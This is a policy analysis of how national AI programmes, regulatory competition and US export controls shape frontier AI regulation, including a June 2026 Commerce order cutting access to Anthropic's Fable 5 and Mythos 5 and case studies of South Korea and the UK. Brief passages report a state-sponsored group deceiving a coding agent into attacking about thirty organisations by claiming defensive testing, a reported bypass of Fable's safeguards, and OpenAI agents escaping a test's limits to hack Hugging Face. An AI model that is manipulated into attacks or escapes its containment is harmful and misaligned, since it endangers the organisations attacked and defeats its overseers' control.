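Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold treat lobbying as part of a larger game between governments and companies. In their "local game", a government first decides whether to regulate. Companies then comply or evade, and the government either steps up enforcement or tolerates the evasion. Finally, a company may withdraw from the market. The possible outcomes are no regulation, compliance, partial evasion and withdrawal. A country may have no regulation because its officials see little harm in AI, because industry has captured them, or because enforcement would cost too much. The absence of a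 law is therefore weak evidence of capture, even in a country with a national champion.

The global game adds competition between governments for investment and influence. Lancieri describes a trade-off between two risks. If countries regulate differently, companies can do business under whichever rules suit them best (regulatory arbitrage). Countries can try to prevent this by closing off their markets, but companies then have to build separate products and lose the savings of large-scale production.

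Lancieri and colleagues see four possible results: countries tolerate one another's different rules, they agree on common ones, one large market's rules spread to the others, or AI splits into separate national systems. They expect "strategic fragmentation", in which governments insist on their own rules in areas such as computing infrastructure and training data, and cooperate where they benefit. Companies can shift any of these results in their favour through regulatory capture, as Lancieri and colleagues say Mistral has partly done in the EU.

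In this game, a sovereign AI programme gives a government more to gain by attracting developers, and so more reason to offer lenient rules. It can also make evasion easier to catch, if it pays for people who understand the technology. The game has no numerical payoffs, so it doesn't establish which effect is larger, and nearly any outcome is consistent with it. The forecast is easier to test, because it would be wrong if countries with large programmes adopted similar frontier laws over the next few years. OpenAI's request that California keep its requirements consistent with the EU's code is a small sign of movement towards similar laws.

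Regulatory competition can also produce a correlation between building AI and light regulation, without capture. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes the American, European, Chinese and Indian regulatory approaches as competing products. India's offer to other countries is to build digital infrastructure as a public good, let companies build on it, and regulate "at the margin". A developing country might choose this approach because it is cheap to adopt. It would then have a national programme and light rules, but the programme would not have caused the light rules.

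### Security exemptions and conditions on public computing

A state that builds AI usually wants to use it, and some of the users will be armed forces and intelligence agencies. They don't want an outside regulator to examine their systems, so legislators exempt them. The exemption becomes a wider problem if a developer can train a model under a defence contract and later sell much the same model to the public. It can also cover more of the industry as the state pays for more of it.

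Legal powers to regulate AI often do not cover the state's own uses of it. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, notes that the EU's regulatory capacity is most limited in fields such as foreign and security policy, where member states have kept much of their authority. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, thought China was more likely than the United States to copy European AI law, but did not expect China to adopt protections against the state's own uses of AI.

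The same spending gives the government a way to impose conditions without passing a law. A ministry that owns a computing centre can require safety tests from anyone who uses it, and a ministry that buys a model can write the tests into the contract. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a much stronger version, in which a developer could obtain the newest AI chips only if it joined a frontier regulation scheme. Companies that refused oversight could then not get enough chips to train a frontier model.

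State ownership works in a similar way. *Regulatory Markets* (2026) contrasts democratic market economies, whose governments have limited influence over the AI industry, with state-capitalist ones such as China, whose governments are not limited in this way. A government that owns part of a developer may be able to demand precautions as a shareholder, but it may also prefer higher profits. Ownership therefore helps safety only if the government uses its influence for that purpose.

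Conditions on public computing have no effect on a company that doesn't need it. Offering access to a machine as small as Poland's Helios would give Poland no influence over SpaceXAI. The Gulf states have more to offer. The access terms of large public computing centres would test this argument. If the centres regularly rented capacity to frontier developers without requiring safety tests, governments would be missing the chance to set safety conditions.

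### Foreign suppliers and domestic substitutes

A country that depends on foreign chips or models may soften its law to keep its supplier happy. The supplier doesn't have to make an explicit threat, because officials know what the country would lose if supply stopped and can remove a clause the supplier would dislike before anyone complains. The pressure may also come from the supplier's government. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier models is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days, even from allies.

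A domestic substitute weakens such a threat. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a foreign model is worth 30 to a country and the best alternative is worth 10. Without the foreign model, the country would be 20 worse off. If a national programme raises the value of the alternative to 25, the loss is only 5, and the government can insist on a law worth 10 to the public. The national model does not have to match the frontier, as long as it can take over the most important work.

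Christoph is stricter, arguing that a programme gives a state bargaining power only if the state then holds something others would find too hard to do without. By this standard, the Swiss model Apertus gives its government no bargaining power, because anyone can download it. Christoph acknowledges that Apertus does give Switzerland some independence from closed providers. That independence is the relevant benefit when a state wants to resist a supplier's pressure.

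A state can also gain independence for much less than the cost of building a national model. Christoph recommends contracts with several suppliers and the right to move data and models between them, which would let the state leave a supplier, provided that someone has tested the move. Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that most countries can train models at the leaders' pace, but think they could control how and where models run.

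Suppliers lose bargaining power when they use it, because customers look for other suppliers. In 2019 Japan restricted exports to South Korea of three chemicals, including photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in chipmaking. According to Christoph, South Korea responded by finding suppliers in Belgium, the United States and Taiwan. A supplier of AI models that cut off a customer over a safety law could expect other customers to look for alternatives too.

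But a national model that runs on American chips may only replace one form of dependence with another. If the substitute theory is right, countries with usable domestic models should give way less often than countries without them when a foreign supplier objects to a draft law. If they give way just as often, either the domestic models are too weak to replace foreign ones or the pressure comes from dependence on foreign chips.

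### Market access and the "Brussels effect"

A threat to relocate loses most of its force when a rule applies to every company that sells in a market, wherever the company is based. Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for cases where companies adjust their products to the EU's rules and then find it simplest to follow those rules everywhere. Bradford gives five conditions for this effect, and a national AI programme affects some of them.

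- The market must be large enough that sellers won't abandon it. American carmakers sold hardly any cars in the EU, so its directive on recyclable parts had little effect on them, while Japanese and Korean carmakers adapted. Building AI doesn't give a country more consumers.
- The state needs regulatory capacity, which includes expertise and the power to exclude companies that break the rules. A national programme can provide the expertise.
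- The state must prefer strict rules. A programme may reduce this preference, for the reasons already given.
- The rules must apply to something that can't move away. Consumers mostly stay where they are, while capital can leave. Users of AI are like other consumers in this respect, but a training run is closer to capital.
- Different versions for different markets must be impractical or too expensive.

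The first four conditions allow a state to bind foreign companies, and only these matter for the relocation claim. The fifth determines whether people in other countries also benefit. In the worked example, a market-access rule brings p close to zero, but it creates a risk that the developer will withdraw its product from the country. How much harm this would do again depends on how good the alternatives are.

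Siegmann and Anderljung applied the conditions to the EU's AI Act in 2022, when it was still a proposal. They argued that separate versions are expensive when a rule forces "early forking", where a company has to change a basic feature early in development and then maintain two systems. They thought developers might make large general-purpose models follow EU rules worldwide, because they would want the products that others build on those models to comply.

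Josephson, in *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence*, was less optimistic about compute thresholds, estimating that Californian rules based on them had a 20% chance of spreading in this way, compared with 80% for rules on personal data in training. One reason was that a developer could save a copy of a model partway through training, before it reached the threshold, and offer that version in California. Another was that there seemed to be little public demand for regulating large models. California has since passed SB 53, which weakens the second reason.

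Whether a law changes a company's behaviour worldwide depends on what it requires. Duties to test and report are more likely to do so than restrictions on what a model may answer. A developer can switch a filter on in one country and off in another, but once it has evaluated a model for dangerous capabilities in Europe, it has the results for every market.

Several later writers expect the AI Act to have less influence abroad than Bradford's theory might suggest. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* and Network Law Review's *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* argue that its Brussels effect will be limited, and Lancieri and colleagues think a general one is unlikely in the short to medium term. The Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* acknowledges that technology companies are increasingly withholding new services from Europeans,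 but finds the main causes of the effect largely intact, including the EU's position as the largest importer of digital services. A developer that withheld its best models from Europe for years and made up the revenue elsewhere would be evidence against the theory, but one that released them a few months late would not, since it would still have decided that the market was worth the cost of compliance.

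Bradford wrote in 2014 that foreign governments could do little to resist the EU's rules. That is less certain for AI, because the United States is home to many of the companies those rules affect and controls much of the technology Europe needs. Abiri describes American pressure on allies to adopt lighter rules. Europe's large market makes it hard for a developer to ignore European law, but it doesn't stop another state from withholding chips or models in retaliation.

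## Export controls and national programmes

A country that runs its AI on American chips or models depends not only on American companies but also on the American government, which can require a licence to export either. These controls applied first to chips and, for eighteen days in June 2026, also to the use of two finished models by allies as well as rivals. That episode is the best evidence so far of what governments do when they lose access to a frontier model.

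### From chips to model weights

In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips, and much of the equipment for making them, to China. Its stated aim was to slow China's military modernisation. A year later it tightened the limits, because Nvidia had designed slightly weaker chips that it could still sell to Chinese customers.

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule, sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. Nearly all other countries, including India, Poland, Switzerland and the UAE, had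 a national limit. According to a White House fact sheet, the limit was about 50,000 advanced chips per country, and orders of up to roughly 1,700 chips would need no licence and would not count towards it.

The limit would have affected national programmes very unequally. Poland's Helios, with 464 chips, was small enough to fall outside it. If Switzerland had bought the 10,752 chips in Alps under the rule, they would have used about a fifth of its allowance. Even if only half the electricity reached the chips, the first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus could power nearly 180,000 chips like the Swiss ones, more than three times the limit. A campus of that size would have needed an operator that Commerce had vetted, because those operators would have had separate, larger allowances.

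The diffusion rule would also have required companies to obtain a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure California later adopted for its frontier law. Open-weight models were exempt. As Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out, the rule controlled the weights but not use of the model as a service. A customer in Warsaw could have kept using an American model over the internet, as long as the weights stayed on approved machines.

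The Commerce Department never enforced the rule. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) quotes the administration's explanation that the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies. A year later, Mayer Brown's lawyers still described the rule as subject to a policy of non-enforcement. The older chip controls on China stayed in place.

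The new administration preferred to promote AI exports, and in July 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program. Under the programme, groups of American companies offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models and applications, and federal agencies help with finance and diplomacy. According to Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told India's AI summit in February 2026 that the United States would help other countries achieve strategic autonomy. A government that accepts such a package gets a national AI programme quickly, but the United States can still require a licence for most of the package's parts.

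### The letter of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of organisations that use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. On 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, after the government learned that researchers at Amazon had reported a way round some of Fable's safeguards.

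Lutnick ordered Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Legally, a foreign person is almost anyone who is not an American citizen or permanent resident. The order therefore covered a German engineer in Munich, the same engineer visiting Boston, and Anthropic's foreign employees in San Francisco.

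Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, Americans included, and left its older models running. Cutting off only foreigners would have required knowing every user's nationality, and an internet address shows only roughly where someone is. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any failure to comply.

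### Was it an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Commerce's regulations also let it inform a particular company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had never before sent one of these "is-informed" letters covering all foreigners, though Just Security notes that it fairly regularly sends private ones to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular Chinese customers.

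Neither power settles whether someone who types a question into Fable has received an export. American law does treat giving controlled source code to a foreigner as an export to that person's country, even within the United States. But the user of a hosted model receives only answers and never sees the code or the weights. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it had none.

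Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* anticipates the government's best reply, which is that access gradually gives away the technology through distillation. A foreign laboratory can put a huge number of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers. The essay argues that this probably wouldn't persuade a court. The export rules let companies release a compiled program to foreigners in the United States, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. If that possibility doesn't count as a release of the source code, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't count as a release of the model's technology.

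Commerce's procedure was also open to question. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not have to. He explained that is-informed letters follow a different process from licences (S&P Global, 2026). His explanation does not cover the 2018 statute, the other power Lutnick cited. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), House members of both parties had asked whether Commerce followed the interagency and public-notice steps that the statute sets for emerging technologies. A customer of Anthropic with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's authority. Commerce lifted the order a week later.

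### How access came back

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he wrote that there were now adequate safeguards "to permit certain trusted partners to access the Claude Mythos 5 Model" (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). The exemption covered a list of American organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed under the licence requirement, so for four days nobody could use it, even though some users had access to Mythos 5.

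On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 stayed restricted to the American organisations while Anthropic negotiated with the government about adding foreign ones.

In return, Anthropic had made commitments that included early access for government testers to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, prompt reports of serious misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that Commerce reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

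These promises resemble the duties in a frontier law. Yet the executive order of 2 June had made pre-release testing voluntary and, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), had explicitly barred mandatory licensing. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew Commerce had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed outside the voluntary scheme. The government had found that it could stop a model by letter, without a licensing system, and used that power to obtain safety commitments. Those commitments bind only one company, and no published standard sets out what would lead to a similar letter to another developer.

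### The security case and the criticism

The danger Lutnick named was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or another country of concern would deploy the models. This danger was more than hypothetical. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group tricked Anthropic's coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations by telling it the work was defensive testing. The agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but only a few break-ins succeeded. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software weaknesses than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable had the same abilities behind its safeguards, so a reported way round them deserved a quick response.

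There is also a reason for a worldwide limit, because an intelligence service that can't open an account from Beijing can open one through a company in a third country. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that a government cannot take back a capability once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late.

Anthropic tested other models on the weaknesses that the Amazon researchers had found with Fable, and reported that several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find them too. If that is right, the order denied China little that it did not already have. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position. A person close to the company also told Reuters that the government had helped to test Fable before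 its release and had approved it.

Hoefer describes two theories of when a government should restrict a model. Under the first, it should do so only if the model materially adds to what an adversary can already do. Under the second, a dangerous capability is enough to justify restriction, regardless of who else has it. The second theory is easier to administer because officials don't have to know what every other model in the world can do, but it would restrict nearly every frontier model. Lutnick didn't specify in his letter which theory he was applying.

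Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Just Security reports that this dispute fed speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out. The treatment of OpenAI counts against this. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners in the same month, reportedly at the government's request.

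The fear of foreign military intelligence was reasonable, but the order was much broader than that fear justified. It shut out the people who defend banks and power grids in allied countries and, for two weeks, their American colleagues.

### How allied governments reacted

The European Commission's first response was mild. On 14 June, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier acknowledged that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns and said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". According to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026), the Commission saw the episode as further proof that Europe needs technological sovereignty, and held that existing EU laws on AI and cybersecurity would help it manage such risks on its own terms. It did not suggest that Europe would have to loosen those laws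 to get its own models.

The statement reflected a practical loss. Anthropic had been arranging for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to use Mythos, and the order stopped this within days. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) describes how Brussels then had to take the matter up with the White House, because the company could no longer decide the matter itself. At the G7 summit in France that week, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen avoided confrontation. She argued that both sides gain if their citizens and companies can safely use the best models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be strong partners in AI*.

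Britain asked for an exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* repeats a Telegraph report that one source put the chance of special treatment at zero and that officials expected any relaxation to apply globally. The relaxation for Fable 5 did apply globally.

French politicians were the most outspoken. The prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced on 16 June that the civil service would adopt a tool built on Mistral's models, and that the French company ChapsVision would replace the American firm Palantir at the domestic intelligence agency. "We cannot rely on the goodwill of certain partners", he said, citing the loss of Anthropic's models. Bergen and Nussbaum, in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies*, add that Palantir replied the same day that its contract with the agency, renewed in late 2025 for several years, was still in force. They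 also report that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called the ban a lesson in over-reliance. Carney had proposed months earlier that middle powers pool their computing resources.

Fable's return did not fully restore the earlier position. On 2 July, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the administration was still keeping allies away from the most powerful models and now valued partners for what they could contribute to winning the AI race.

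### What controls do to other countries' programmes

Export controls affect a national programme in several ways, some of which pull against each other.

Export controls give states a motive to build their own technology. After American officials allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, Beijing tried to create demand for domestic chips by discouraging Chinese laboratories from buying it, even though it was better than anything Chinese firms could supply. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that three years of chip controls pushed China into building a cheaper and more independent industry. They report that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, the share of Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. This is good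 evidence that Chinese models have become popular with developers who compare models, but weaker evidence that the controls backfired, because nobody knows how large the American lead would be without them, and China was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022.

The motive also affects regulation. In the worked example, fear of a cut-off raises V, the value of the domestic industry, and so favours lenient rules.

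Export controls also limit what a state can build, because a government that wants a frontier model may be unable to get the chips. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill described by Mayer Brown, would extend the US Commerce Department's authority to the use of controlled items, such as these chips, over the internet. If the department required licences for such use, a Gulf or South-East Asian government that planned to fund part of a national data centre by renting it to Chinese firms could need Washington's approval.

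A developer's home state can also restrict what other countries may use, and a market-access rule such as the EU's AI Act cannot override that power. A loss of access affects regulators as well as customers. Chatham House warns that limits on foreign access keep out other countries' AI safety institutes, which weakens the evidence on which everyone's rules depend. ENISA lost its chance to examine Mythos just when European officials most needed to know what the model could do. A foreign export control can therefore make a state's own expertise less useful by denying its experts the models they would examine.

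Finally, controls can make it harder for a developer to move its assets abroad. Its most valuable asset is a file of model weights, which it could copy to another country in hours. The diffusion rule would have regulated such transfers, but Commerce is not enforcing it, and no general rule on weights has taken its place. Commerce can still send another letter, and its legal case would be stronger than in June because, according to the Harvard Law Review, access to the weights themselves is probably a release of technology. An order like Lutnick's would also make it harder to staff a laboratory abroad. A developer that opened one in Paris would need a licence before its French staff could work on the model.

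Graylin and Rosenwasser infer that a ban on foreigners locks most engineers out of their own models, because up to 70% of technical employees at the leading laboratories are foreign-born. This overstates the effect, since many people born abroad are now citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover. Even so, a company that depends on foreign talent would struggle to work under such an order for long.

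In the relocation claim, p is the chance that strict rules drive an American developer out of the country. Washington can lower p with export controls, but these controls don't help California, because a company can move its model weights to Texas without exporting anything.

### Did the June directive speed up national programmes?

Many commentators expected the export controls to spur national AI programmes. Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026) collects calls for European models from politicians in several countries, including the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe, who compared AI with electricity. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026), published three days after the letter, proposed measures for greater digital autonomy. But politicians had been calling for European models long before June 2026, and these opinions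 and proposals did not commit any funding.

The CNAS index cannot settle the matter, because its latest data end less than three weeks after the letter.

Several developments that people credited to the directive had begun before it. On 16 June, Business Today's *India accelerates AI development by backing 12 AI projects* (2026) linked a dozen Indian projects to the ban. But in February the Indian government's Press Information Bureau had already described 12 domestic models being developed under the IndiaAI Mission, and New Kerala's *India AI Mission Builds Foundation with 38K GPUs, Indigenous Models* (2026) had reported that the mission had shortlisted 12 teams, including Sarvam AI and IIT Bombay. These are almost certainly the same projects, since both the number and the programme match.

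Reports that investors might nearly double Mistral's valuation, to €20 billion, similarly came out on the day of the letter but before the order became public. Graylin and Rosenwasser list three models that appeared soon after the ban: GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, released the next day; a model from the city government of Rio de Janeiro, released a day later; and Fugu Ultra from the Japanese laboratory Sakana. They write that none of this was coincidence. The directive plainly influenced the marketing, since Z.ai advertised access without borders and Sakana advertised a model free of export-control risk, but it can't have caused the training of GLM-5.2, which was ready the following morning.

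Lecornu's announcement is better evidence, because a head of government gave the cut-off as a reason for a purchase. But four days is very little time to choose a supplier for the whole civil service, so officials had probably settled most of it beforehand. The directive may have brought the announcement forward, or made it easier to defend. Buying a tool from Mistral also gives the company revenue without committing the state to new computing power or a new model.

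The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, concluded in a report of 31 July that the withdrawal had renewed other countries' efforts to rely less on American AI, according to MeriTalk's (2026) summary. This implies that the efforts already existed. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes allied governments' reactions as mixed, which fits the contrast between Lecornu and von der Leyen.

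Showing that the directive accelerated national programmes would require a budget or project approved after 12 June that was larger or earlier than planned, and an official document citing the directive as a reason. None of the Indian, French or commercial examples meets that test. So far the directive has demonstrably changed how governments talk about dependence and may have changed some of their purchases, but its effect on what they build is unproven. Any new money should appear first in the 2027 national budgets, which are the first that most finance ministries have drafted since the letter.

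## Case reports: South Korea, the United Kingdom and the European Union

South Korea, the United Kingdom and the European Union all spend public money on AI computing, and all depend on American chips. South Korea has a binding frontier law that it has barely enforced so far. The EU has a stricter law, which it has been able to enforce since August 2026. The UK has no such law, although it tests frontier models more thoroughly than almost any other government does. The order in which these governments acted, and the reasons their officials gave, provide some evidence of whether their sovereign AI programmes caused these differences.

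### South Korea: one ministry for the models and the law

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT has an unusually clear dual role. It funds a national project in which Korean companies train models from scratch, decides which teams stay in the project, and implements the country's AI law, the AI Basic Act. The act aims to protect human rights and dignity while "strengthening national competitiveness", according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*.

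The act became law on 21 January 2025 and took effect a year later. The ministry didn't choose the project's first five teams until August 2025, so legislators can't have softened the act to suit those teams. But legislators left important details to a decree, including the compute threshold for the act's safety duties. The ministry presented its plan for the decree on 17 September 2025, about six weeks after choosing the teams. If the project led to weaker rules, it probably did so through the decree.

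The ministry set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reports that this figure follows an American national security memorandum and is less strict than the EU's 10²⁵. Developers of covered models must identify, assess and reduce risks. These duties apply only to models that also meet other criteria, which the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, lists as the use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights.

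SK Telecom trained A.X K1 for the national project. Only the 33 billion parameters that the model uses for each token count towards the computation. With about 10 trillion training tokens, the usual approximation gives

6 × (33 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The computation used to train A.X K1 was a fiftieth of South Korea's threshold and a fifth of the EU's, so the model would have fallen below the threshold even if the ministry had chosen the EU's lower figure. The Swiss universities used more than three times as much computation to train Apertus, although it has far fewer total parameters.

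The choice of threshold could matter for a successor. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The model would fall below the Korean threshold, but its developer would have extra duties if it sold the model in the EU. The ministry may have had such a model in mind, but the reason it gave was the American precedent.

### Which models exceed the Korean threshold

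In September 2025 the ministry held that no model anywhere met the standard, though it expected some to do so soon. Some models had probably already met the computation requirement. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of training runs, put Grok 3 and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's AI company, at between 4 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Both were released before the ministry presented its plan.

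Most leading developers don't publish the training compute of their current models, so outsiders can't compile a complete list of those above the threshold. But 10²⁶ FLOP is no longer hard to reach. At the speed of the chips that trained the Swiss model Apertus, 100,000 chips would pass it in about 37 days. The chips that SpaceXAI expects to have by the end of 2026 could do so in under three days. The newest flagship models from the largest American companies have therefore probably passed the threshold, while no Korean model is known to have come close.

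For now, the safety duties apply only to foreign developers, if they apply to anyone. The ministry planned for this by requiring large foreign companies to appoint a representative in South Korea. According to the International Trade Administration, the requirement covers companies with total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million), AI revenue of at least 10 billion won, or a million daily users in the country. The government could have favoured its own developers by enforcing the safety duties strictly, since this would not have burdened any of them. It has not done so, which is evidence against explaining its policy simply as protectionism.

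### A year without fines

The ministry has suspended fines for at least the first year. An official told Asia Business Daily that the law was "not a regulation intended to punish" but a guide to help the industry adapt, and promised consulting and financial support for smaller companies. *South Korea unveils draft AI decree* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the ministry kept the other regulatory provisions in the formal draft it published in November 2025, even though the industry had asked for changes.

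The relief seems to have grown before the law took effect. Under the September plan, officials could still investigate and order corrections during the year without fines. According to the International Trade Administration, the ministry now generally defers investigations too, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life. Deferring investigations probably matters more than suspending fines, which are capped at 30 million won (about $20,000). A large developer would hardly notice a fine that size, but with few investigations the ministry will learn little about how developers manage their risks.

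This may support the weakening claim, since the ministry describes its approach as "minimum regulation" and has an obvious interest in the success of the companies it funds. But a new law often has a period of adjustment, and many of the companies that benefit are small firms that use AI and have no part in the national project. South Korea was also negotiating with Washington over tariffs in 2025, which gave it a reason to adopt an American threshold and to be lenient with American developers. The ministry's published reasons don't show which of these mattered most.

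The first year ends on 22 January 2027. If the ministry extends the suspension for everyone because the guidance isn't ready, that will be weak evidence about the project. It would be stronger evidence if the ministry resumed enforcement against companies that use AI but kept the suspension for developers of large models, or raised the threshold as a Korean model approached it.

### The United Kingdom: a promised bill

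The Labour government elected in July 2024 has still not introduced the binding rules it promised for frontier developers. Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary, had said that Labour would put the voluntary codes "on a statutory footing" and require frontier developers to release their safety data, as quoted in PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*. In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, confirmed that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

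The UK government has introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the bill tightens security rules for services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres and IT providers, and requires reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. These duties fall on organisations that an AI system might attack, rather than on the company that trained it.

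The government may extend this regime. In October it said it would explore how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, and would consider the risk of AI systems escaping human control, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). A reporting scheme could eventually resemble the incident reporting that California and New York require. It would fall well short of Kyle's promise, because a developer would have to report only after something had gone wrong.

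### The sovereignty plan and the order of events

While the bill was pending, the government spent money on AI. Its AI Hardware Plan, which the press often calls the sovereignty plan, is worth £1.1 billion. According to the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*, £750 million of this is for a national supercomputer, including £400 million for chips. Of the chip money, £150 million is an advance commitment to buy new designs from start-ups and British firms. The government has also set up a Sovereign AI Unit with £500 million, according to Digital Catapult's *The UK at the AI frontier*.

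At an assumed price of £30,000 per chip, £400 million would buy about 13,000 chips, slightly more than Switzerland has in its Alps supercomputer. That would be enough to train a model like Apertus and more than enough to run tests on large open-weight models, but it would not give Britain a competitor to the leading American developers.

The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) is unlikely to have stopped the bill, because it came out on 8 June 2026, when the promise of a bill was already two years old. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* places the plan after a warning from MPs about reliance on allies, but that warning came later, in July. The American order that cut off Anthropic's models can't have prompted the plan either, because it came four days after the plan.

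But the plan was part of a change of priorities that had already begun. In March 2026 Hersey (2026), in *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern*, reported that national capability and economic growth had replaced safety as the government's main stated concerns about AI. The minister for artificial intelligence thought the government's testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), needed no further statutory powers, because the government could regulate quickly if things went wrong.

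This is fairly good evidence for a mild version of the weakening claim, in which a government focused on building AI gives less attention to regulating it. It doesn't establish that one priority displaced the other, because ministers might have dropped the bill even if they had spent nothing on chips. They may, for instance, have feared losing American investment, which *From Turing to Tomorrow* gives as a possible reason for the early delay.

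In July several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked the government in a letter whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Five months after the incident there is no bill on frontier AI, so the promise to regulate quickly has not held up well.

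Onwurah also raised a possible conflict of interest. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had accepted a lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds advanced research, much of it related to AI. Onwurah asked how the government would protect the agency's independence. Such ties could give a developer influence over policy, but the letter contains no evidence that they affected the bill.

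### Why ministers say there is no bill

In a letter of 23 September, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan kept "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan (2026)). He was more definite at the Labour Party's conference that autumn. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese (2026)) reports that he did not want to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain lacks the power and data centres to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans, and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there anyway.

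Neither reason is convincing. Both concern the training of models in Britain, whereas most of the risk to British people comes from models trained elsewhere. A market-access rule would cover those models even if the country had no data centres. The government is also weakening its argument that a lack of computing power makes a frontier law unnecessary by spending £750 million on a supercomputer.

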